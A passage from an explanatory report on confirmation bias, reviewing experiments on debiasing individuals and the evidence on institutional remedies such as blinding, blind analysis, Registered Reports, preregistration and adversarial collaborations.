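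Officers who had looked for contradictions did propose more steps that could test their assumptions, but two people who classified the proposals agreed on only 56% of them, and the effect disappeared when the researchers counted only the officers who had followed the instructions. There may also have been little bias to remove, because in a small pilot study, readers who saw only the incriminating facts did not rate the man as clearly more likely to be guilty than an unknown person.

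### Two rules instead of one

In their last experiment, Tweney and colleagues changed the number task itself. They told students that every triple was either a DAX or a MED, that 2-4-6 was a DAX, and that they had to find the rule for each. DAX meant "increasing numbers" and MED meant everything else, so the problem was logically the same as Wason's. About 60% of students were right the first time they announced their answer, compared with the usual 20% or so.

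By the usual count, these students made even fewer negative tests than students doing the ordinary task. Suppose a student thinks DAX means "going up in twos" and MED means "going up unevenly". She tries 2-4-7 because it fits her idea of a MED, and hears that it is a DAX. In the ordinary task, 2-4-7 would be a negative test of her hypothesis, and she probably wouldn't have thought of it. Here it is a positive test of her other hypothesis, so her habit of testing cases that fit her ideas leads her to the one that proves her wrong, even if she isn't trying to falsify anything.

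Scientists had recommended something similar long before. In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that a researcher with a single theory comes to love it as a parent loves a child, and advised keeping several "working hypotheses" so that none would become the favourite. In his example, rivers, glaciers and movements of the Earth's crust might all have helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, so a geologist who looked only for signs of ice could find plenty and miss the other causes. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure he called "strong inference". A scientist should list rival hypotheses, run an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one of them, and repeat the process with those that remain.

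Platt thought this method explained why molecular biology had advanced so quickly. But he chose fields that were already succeeding. To test this explanation, he would also have needed to know how often slower fields used the method.

The experiments give only partial support to this advice. Tweney and colleagues told students to keep several hypotheses in mind during the ordinary number task, but this didn't help them find the rule. Lenz and colleagues describe Barbara O'Brien's study of criminal investigation, in which people became less biased when they had to say why their first hypothesis might be wrong, but not when they only had to think of alternatives. The DAX task may work better because it gives students a second category to explain and tells them which category each triple belongs to. Students who invent a rival hypothesis themselves can leave it undeveloped and keep testing their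 favourite.

Real theories also differ from DAX and MED, where every case that isn't one must be the other. An experiment that refutes the volcanic explanation of the dinosaurs' extinction doesn't establish that a meteor caused it, because both explanations could be wrong or both causes could have contributed.

### Imagining the opposite result

Another remedy applies to evidence a person has already found. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reported two experiments with a total of 150 participants. In one, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read conflicting studies of deterrence, as in the 1979 experiment. The researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to consider at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

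The appeal to be fair had little effect, but participants who imagined the opposite result were much less inclined to favour the study that agreed with them. In the other experiment, which used Snyder and Swann's interview task, participants chose more balanced questions when the materials drew their attention to the opposite personality. An appeal to be fair again worked less well.

People who think they are already being fair have no reason to change anything when asked to be fair. Asking them how they would have judged the opposite result gives them something definite to do. For example, a death penalty supporter who objects to how the researchers picked the states has to consider whether she would have objected if the same states had shown deterrence.

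The exercise can go too far, though, because a surprising result is sometimes a fair reason to suspect a hidden mistake. The exercise is safest for judging features that the result can't affect, such as sample size.

Considering the opposite may also be less reliable than the 1984 experiments suggest. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested it in a Registered Report, an article that a journal accepts on its question and methods before the results are known. Participants in the control group preferred to read information that agreed with their views, and judged it more favourably. Neither considering the opposite nor teaching people about the bias did much to reduce either tendency. Telling people about social norms made their choice of reading less one-sided, but no technique significantly changed how they judged what they read. The journal would have published the report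 whatever the results, so its negative finding deserves considerable weight against the 1984 experiments.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested a related exercise on experts. They studied anchoring, in which a suggested number pulls people's estimates towards it, and found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. The experts had no theory to defend, however, so this may be an easier case than a scientist judging a rival's paper.

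### Practice with feedback

More ambitious training leads people to commit the error and then shows them what they did. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), a study funded by a US intelligence agency, tested a computer game and a video. Players of the game searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out confirmation bias and two other biases. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems. The game took about an hour. The half-hour video explained the same biases without practice or feedback.

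The researchers randomly assigned people to play the game or watch the video, and 243 completed the first session. Confirmation bias fell by 1.09 standard deviations immediately after the game and by 0.38 after the video. Two months later, the reductions were 0.58 and 0.26. The players also improved on kinds of problems that the game hadn't covered.

Immediately after training, people who had watched the video scored higher than the players on recognizing the biases and telling them apart (69 points out of 100, against 59). But they showed more bias in their own answers, which suggests that knowing what confirmation bias is does little to prevent it.

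The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Everyone received some training, so practice on similar problems could explain part of the gain, although the researchers used a different version of the test each time. Some problems came from Wason's puzzles and the interview task, where a preference for confirming cases counts as an error. A player who only learned to avoid positive tests could score well on these and then do worse in the many situations where, as Klayman and Ha showed, a positive test is the better choice.

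Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the training affected a decision that students had no reason to connect with it. Business students in Paris played the game at various times over 20 days. In one of their ordinary classes, they had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures at races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

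Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% decided to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. The training therefore seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven. (The paper's summary says that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but these percentages give a relative reduction of 19%.)

The students chose their own training dates, so the groups may have differed to begin with, and those who trained early did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this difference. It was larger among the 50 students who played the game within a day of doing the case. In that group, 50% of those already trained chose to race, compared with 86% of those not yet trained. Students who choose neighbouring dates are probably more alike, so this result is somewhat reassuring, though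 the sample is small.

It is less clear what the students had learned. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.5 on average, against 2.1), but not significantly more against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the key fact in the case. Because withdrawing was the right answer, students would also have looked less biased if the game had only made them more cautious. Sellier and colleagues argue against this explanation because students' confidence in their decisions didn't account for the effect. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have been a better check.

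The experiment also gives little evidence about how long the benefit lasts. Of the 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier, 63% decided to race. That isn't significantly different from the 57% among those who had played it 11 days earlier, but with so few students, it isn't clearly different from the untrained group's 72% either.

### What the trials show together

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 students. Across all the biases studied, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, enough for a typical trained student to do better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial's methods had an unclear or high risk of bias, and there were some signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, so the true effect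 could be smaller.

The result for confirmation bias was worse than the average. When the University of Queensland (2025) announced the review, it said that training can reverse erroneous thinking and gave confirmation bias as an example. But *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an informal account of the project by members of the team, says that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge through education". Students could understand the bias and still look for information that agreed with them. In the review, games worked better than lectures and immediate feedback seemed to help, which fits the results of Morewedge and colleagues.

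Longer practice can have lasting effects on other errors. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes. The teachers introduced each rule with an easy example, got the students to commit to it, and then spent months giving them harder cases in which they tended to forget it. One rule was that "causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls". Four of the five errors the class targeted fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the improvement was still there 16 months later.

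Confirmation bias wasn't one of the five, and it may be harder to teach people to avoid. A student can check whether an argument has a control group, but there is no equally simple check for whether an argument is one-sided. Still, many of the errors Nickerson lists, such as the physicians' faith in bleeding, come from missing comparisons, so a scientist who always asked for a control would avoid some of them.

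### Expertise and the bias blind spot

Most of these participants were students. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied 56 people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with 116 master's students in related subjects. Everyone took a test, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, worked through the racing case as a group and took another test. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on problems unrelated to risk, and both groups improved by about the same amount.

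Experience might have made the analysts less biased, or the government might have selected people who already reasoned well. The improvement is also uncertain, because there was no untrained comparison group and the analysts took the second test on the same day. Some problems concerned the analysts' own field, but they were puzzles with known answers. None of these trials tested how scientists judge evidence about a theory they have spent years defending.

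Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce bias much. In 2007 Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked students to rate contentious factual claims related to their own sex, religion, smoking or drinking. The students' own positions influenced their ratings about as strongly among those with higher cognitive ability as among the rest.

People also tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the "bias blind spot" in 2002. The analysts and the students showed it equally. Those who thought themselves unusually unbiased were about as biased as the rest, with correlations close to zero. Some of the confirmation bias scales were not very reliable, which would weaken any correlation, but the researchers cite earlier work that also found no relationship.

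Heerma van Voss and colleagues attribute the blind spot to people judging others' bias by what they do but looking for their own by introspection. A scientist can remember meaning to be fair and can list her reasons for rejecting a paper, but she can't observe the process that brought those reasons to mind. The training reduced the blind spot slightly, but the people whose blind spot shrank most were not the ones whose confirmation bias fell most. A scientist may therefore come to accept that she is as biased as her colleagues and still judge their papers much as she did before.

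## Can research institutions reduce the bias?

An editor who doubts that her referees are fair can ask for their verdict before the experiment takes place, when there are no results for them to like or dislike. Other rules hide information from the people who collect or analyse the data, or get opposing scientists to agree on a test beforehand. These rules try to keep bias out of the published record rather than make scientists less biased, as training does, so most studies of the rules measure changes in that record.

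### Hiding who had the treatment

In many clinical trials, an assessor judges whether each patient has improved. Blinding means that the assessor doesn't know which patients had the treatment. To measure the benefit of blinding, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues used trials where blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. This is better than comparing trials that blind their assessors with trials that don't, because researchers who blind their assessors probably take other precautions too.

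*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 review, gives results for three kinds of subjective outcome. For yes-or-no judgements, knowing who had the treatment lowered the odds ratio by 36% on average (confidence interval 4% to 57%), which made treatments look better than they were. If a treatment did nothing and half the patients in each group failed to recover, an unblinded assessor with a bias of that size would record failure in 50% of the untreated patients but only 39% of the treated ones. Unblinded assessors also exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations on rating scales, and they exaggerated it when judging how soon something happened to a patient.

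Blinding assessors makes less difference when there is little to interpret. Four other analyses in the review mixed subjective and objective outcomes, and found almost no difference on average. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) compared 858 trials and found no difference for drug side effects, even subjective ones. Assessors may be more biased about whether a drug works than about whether it causes headaches. But this comparison was between different trials, which *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) treats as less certain evidence than comparisons within the same trial.

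An assessor can often be blinded even when the patients are not, for example by reading scans without names on them. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) reviewed 258 trials from four leading medical journals. In 125 of them, some of the people involved knew who had which treatment and someone had to assess the outcome. Researchers seldom reported blinding the assessor.

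Biologists have the same problem when they study animals. They expect ants from the same nest to get along, and a 2013 analysis described in Nautilus' *The best way to reduce research bias is hiding in plain view* found that blinded studies reported much more aggression between nestmates than studies that didn't mention blinding. Observers who knew that two ants were nestmates may have overlooked some of their fights. The analysis concluded that the problem was not bad enough to invalidate most of the studies.

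### Hiding the answer from the analyst

A physicist can avoid knowing her result until she has finished the analysis, even though she usually can't forget which particle she is measuring. Frank Dunnington did this in the early 1930s when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. According to UBC's *Blind Analyses*, he needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate the ratio. He used a nominal value of 340 degrees throughout the analysis and measured the true angle only after he had settled everything else. He thought it "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value".

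In modern blind analysis, a computer alters the data, and the researchers don't learn how until the analysis is nearly complete (Stanford University, 2015). The computer might add a secret number to every result or swap the labels on two groups.

Blind analysis, in which a computer adds a secret number to the data, prevents researchers from stopping their checks when the answer looks right. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10 and a physicist expects 8. Her data contain four mistakes: two add 1 to the result and two subtract 1, so her first answer is 10. She thinks this is too high, looks for mistakes that could have raised it, and finds both. Her answer is now 8, so she stops. Both corrections were right, but her result is worse because the two mistakes that lowered it remain. If the computer had added a secret 37 to the data, she would have started with 47 and ended with 45, and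 she could not have used her expectation of 8 to decide when to stop.

Under blind analysis, Millikan could not have written some of his notes on his oil drops, because he could not have dropped a reading for being too high. Blind analysis would also have settled the dispute over whether Dyson rejected the blurred photographs of the 1919 eclipse because of the blur. But it can delay the discovery of mistakes, since an absurd answer is a useful warning and a blinded analyst won't see it until the end. She can look for the mistake then, as long as she reports that she did so after seeing the answer.

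The psychologist MacCoun and the Nobel-winning physicist Perlmutter (2015) want other sciences to adopt blind analysis. They say it also exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which can prompt new ideas as well as closer scrutiny. Their reasoning is convincing, but the benefit is harder to measure than in clinical trials, where a blinded and an unblinded assessor can judge the same patients. Measuring it properly would require many pairs of teams to analyse the same data, with only one team in each pair blinded.

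### Accepting a study before it has results

Referees usually see a paper's results, even if the analyst was blinded. Mahoney sent one group of his reviewers a paper without results, and a parapsychology journal was already trying a similar idea.

*Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes how one journal tried to reduce bias. In 1974, Martin Johnson, a professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, argued that experimenters should write most of a paper first, leaving gaps for the data, and begin the experiment only when an editor had promised to publish it. He and his colleague Sybo Schouten then founded the European Journal of Parapsychology, which from 1976 asked authors to submit their hypotheses, design, number of participants and statistical methods in advance. They wanted to stop researchers from leaving failed studies unpublished and from changing a hypothesis to fit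 the data.

Until 1993, the journal published both ordinary papers and papers that its editors had accepted in advance. A research assistant removed the page that showed which kind each paper was, and two of the researchers then counted the hypotheses and the significant results. In the papers accepted in advance, 11 of 131 hypotheses had significant support (8.4%), compared with 66 of 232 in the ordinary papers (28.4%). Chance alone should produce about 5%, or roughly 7 significant results in the first group and 12 in the second. If psychic powers don't exist, most of the 54 results beyond that number in the ordinary papers came from selective reporting, flexible analysis or flaws in the experiments. Parapsychology is therefore a good field for measuring how many positive results these problems can produce when there is no real effect.

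However, authors chose how to submit, and those who planned ahead may also have run better experiments. The journal apparently didn't keep the original plans, so nobody can check how closely authors followed them. Wiseman and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial.

Mainstream psychology took up the idea in 2013, when the journal Cortex adopted a proposal by Chris Chambers. In a modern Registered Report, referees can ask for changes to the plan before the journal accepts it. After the study, referees check that the researchers followed the plan. By 2018, more than a hundred journals accepted such papers.

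In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% would be suspicious even without a comparison. Suppose that half of psychologists' hypotheses are true, and that a study confirms a true one 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Then 1,000 studies would give 425 positive results and 575 negative ones. For 96% of published results to be positive, journals would have to publish all the positive results and only about 18 of the negative ones, or researchers would have to turn many negative results into positive ones by choosing a different analysis. Even if every hypothesis were true, such studies should confirm only 80%.

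It is less clear how much of the gap between 96% and 44% is due to Registered Reports. Psychologists choose whether to use the format, and it appeals most to those who expect trouble publishing, such as those testing a risky idea or repeating a famous experiment they doubt. Such studies would have fewer positive results in any journal. To isolate the effect of the format, somebody would have to randomly assign similar studies to the two kinds of review.

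### What newer comparisons add

Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, studied a weaker rule, preregistration alone. Researchers deposit their plan in a public registry before collecting data, but no journal promises to publish the results. The University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit has run such a registry for experiments on psychic powers since 2012. Wiseman and Watt compared its studies with unregistered ones in the same journals and summarized earlier comparisons, including the one by Scheel and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of hypotheses or results that were positive.

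| Studies compared | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| European Journal of Parapsychology | 8% | 28% |
| Parapsychology, Koestler registry | 16% | 47% |
| Psychology, Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, first hypothesis, mixed types of registration | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, all formal analyses, mixed types of registration | 48% | 66% |
| Psychology, registries only | about 68% | about 68% |

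In the last row, registering a plan seems to have made no difference. Wiseman and Watt think that most psychology registries scrutinize plans too little and make it too easy to hide a study. The Koestler registry's administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, have asked for changes to almost all of them, and don't let anyone withdraw a plan once testing has started. This explanation is sensible but far from proven, because the registries being compared also serve different fields.

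The Edinburgh comparison has weaknesses of its own. Watt helped set up the registry. She and Wiseman counted the registered hypotheses from the registration documents, so they must have known which group each study belonged to, unlike in 2019. Eight of the 53 confirmatory studies had not yet reported results, and researchers had abandoned five more. If most of those had failed, the true success rate would be lower than 16%.

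A change in American medical research comes closer to a natural experiment. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from before and after 2000, when researchers had to begin registering their plans. According to Wiseman and colleagues, 57% of the earlier trials reported a significant effect, compared with 8% of the later ones. Because registration was mandatory, differences between researchers who choose to register and those who don't can't explain the drop. But other things may have changed around the same time. For example, existing treatments may have improved, leaving new drugs less room to do better.

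### Plans on paper

Researchers can follow the rule in form only. A plan to "test whether immigration reduces support for social programmes" would have allowed nearly all of the 1,253 models in the study of many teams. Even a precise plan helps only if someone compares it with the finished paper. Wiseman and Watt report that in about a third of registered clinical trials, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the one in the plan. A registry at least lets readers detect the switch.

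Registered Reports are harder to evade because referees see both the plan and the paper, but referees can still reject a question they dislike. A behaviourist reviewing a proposal to test whether rewards can backfire might call the question uninteresting or keep finding faults in the design. She would have less reason to do so than Mahoney's reviewers had, because she doesn't know how the experiment will turn out and, if she believes her own theory, she expects the results to support it.

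The risk is greater for a hypothesis that nearly everyone thinks is false. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, colleagues expect little from testing such an idea, though a journal would value the result if the idea proved true. With Registered Reports, the journal decides before the result is known, so only the colleagues' low expectations count. The format could therefore protect unwelcome results but make tests of unwelcome ideas harder to publish. A journal can reduce this risk by also accepting finished papers, as the European Journal of Parapsychology did.

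### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method, and McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness* describes a recent example that followed his framework. The two sides find a case where their theories predict different results, agree on how to test it, and write down what each possible result would mean. Neutral researchers usually collect the data. Both sides can comment on the results, but everyone can see what they wrote beforehand.

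Agreeing in advance on a likelihood ratio for each possible result addresses a kind of bias that Registered Reports don't. A scientist who sees an unwelcome result may decide that her theory had never really predicted a different one. If she and her opponent have already agreed on the ratios, she can keep her prior but has much less freedom to reinterpret the evidence.

The method needs an opponent, so it can't help a field in which everyone shares a mistaken belief. It is also slow and expensive.

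### Believers and sceptics test precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. In the first, participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the answer at random after they had guessed. When the hidden picture was erotic, they guessed correctly in 53.07% of 1,560 trials, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

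Other researchers tried to repeat the experiment, but believers and sceptics could each find reasons to dismiss the replications they didn't like. When Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues got a negative result, Bem objected to their choice of pictures. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) describes the Transparent Psi Project, which tried to settle such objections in advance. Kekecs and colleagues recruited a panel of 15 researchers who thought Bem's results showed extrasensory perception and 14 who didn't. Bem himself took part. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed that the design was sound and approved a written conclusion for each possible outcome.

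The team took unusual care to show that they had followed the plan. Their software sent the data straight to an outside archive that kept every version, so nobody could quietly delete a bad session. The public could watch the results come in. Experimenters had to film a practice session and show that they could follow the instructions, and outside auditors inspected the project. The auditors found that a wrong setting had caused the server to keep overwriting its record of who had logged in, but they thought it very unlikely that anyone had changed the data unnoticed.

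Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who made 37,836 guesses on erotic trials. At Bem's rate, about 20,080 of these would have been right. About 18,876 (49.89%) were right, some 40 fewer than expected by chance. The team also checked whether unusually bad guessers might be cancelling out the results of gifted ones, as some parapsychologists suggest. If so, people who did well on half of their trials should have done well on the other half, but there was almost no correlation (0.026).

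According to the conclusion the panel had approved, this result was 72 times as likely if people were guessing at random as if they could beat chance. Someone who had been 90% sure that the experiment would work should therefore have ended up only 11% sure. The conclusion also included the caveat that extrasensory perception might be too rare or too weak for this design to detect. The sceptics had accepted this caveat before anyone knew the result, so it looks less like an excuse than it would if believers had added it after losing.

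Kekecs and colleagues planned to ask the panel members later what they thought but had not done so when they published, so it is unclear whether the project changed any believer's mind. The team also used so many safeguards at once that the project can't show how much the agreement between opponents contributed. Its clearest achievement is a negative result that believers can't easily blame on a hostile design, because people on their own side had approved the design.

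### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium took on a harder dispute, about how the brain produces conscious experience. According to the global neuronal workspace theory of Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it across the brain. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory instead identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think the right kind of network lies mainly at the back of the brain.

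*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an experiment that researchers began planning in 2018. Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers first agreed on three predictions for each theory, and on what would count as passing or failing. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. Neutral teams recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in 34 epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull. The theories' supporters did not collect or analyse the data.

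| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Activity at the front of the brain reveals what a person sees | Yes for faces against objects, but mostly not for which way a face was turned |
| Workspace | The front responds when a picture appears and again when it disappears | Only when it appeared |
| Workspace | The front briefly synchronizes with areas that recognize faces or objects | No on the agreed measure, but yes on another |
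| Integrated information | The back reveals what a person sees, and adding the front doesn't help | Yes |
| Integrated information | The back stays active for as long as the picture is there | Yes at a few electrodes, but information about which way a face was turned faded |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronized throughout | No, only briefly |

The workspace theory's most serious failure was its prediction that the front of the brain would respond when a picture disappeared. None of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it at ten electrodes elsewhere, so the method could detect it. Integrated information theory failed most seriously in predicting lasting synchrony, which did not appear. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

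### How the losers responded

Both sides found support for their own theory. Tononi's side said the results confirmed the importance of the back of the brain and blamed the missing synchrony on a shortage of electrodes. This explanation has some merit, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the prediction, compared with 472 at the front. The team could not add more because surgeons place electrodes to treat patients. But the magnetic recordings, which covered the whole head, did not show lasting synchrony either. Tononi's side also objected to how the team had analysed those recordings.

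The workspace theory's defenders replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They emphasized the response when pictures appeared and the signs of synchrony with the front of the brain. They added that the experiment used only clearly visible pictures, so it could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. They are right, but the design already had this limitation when the theory's supporters approved it. If a response to visible pictures in the front of the brain supports the theory, the absence of one also counts against it.

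In 2026 Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for related experiments on monkeys and mice. They say the workspace theory makes no strong prediction in that design about the moment when a stimulus disappears. The different design may justify this, but without a strong prediction, the new experiments won't retest the theory's clearest failure.

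Other scientists objected to the project itself. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for Nature and thought that the team had not specified carefully enough where in the brain to test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, with 124 signatures, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Another critic, Joel Snyder, argued that other theories could have made the same predictions. This weakens the support a theory gets from a successful prediction, but Ferrante and colleagues point out that a failed prediction counts against all the theories that share it.

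Neither side gave up its theory, but this alone doesn't prove they were biased. The experiment tested predictions about where and when the brain should be active, not the mathematical ideas behind either theory, so a supporter could reasonably change the details and keep the core. If a supporter was 90% confident in her theory and thought the prediction was three times as likely to fail if the theory was false as if it was true, she should still be 75% confident after the failure. The published replies contain arguments but no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the supporters lost even that much confidence.

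The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". If he is right, an adversarial collaboration mainly benefits students choosing a theory and scientists in neighbouring fields. They can compare each side's advance predictions with its later explanations, which they usually can't do when each camp runs its own experiments. They may still rate the study by whether they like its results, because none of these rules controls how people read a paper after it is published.
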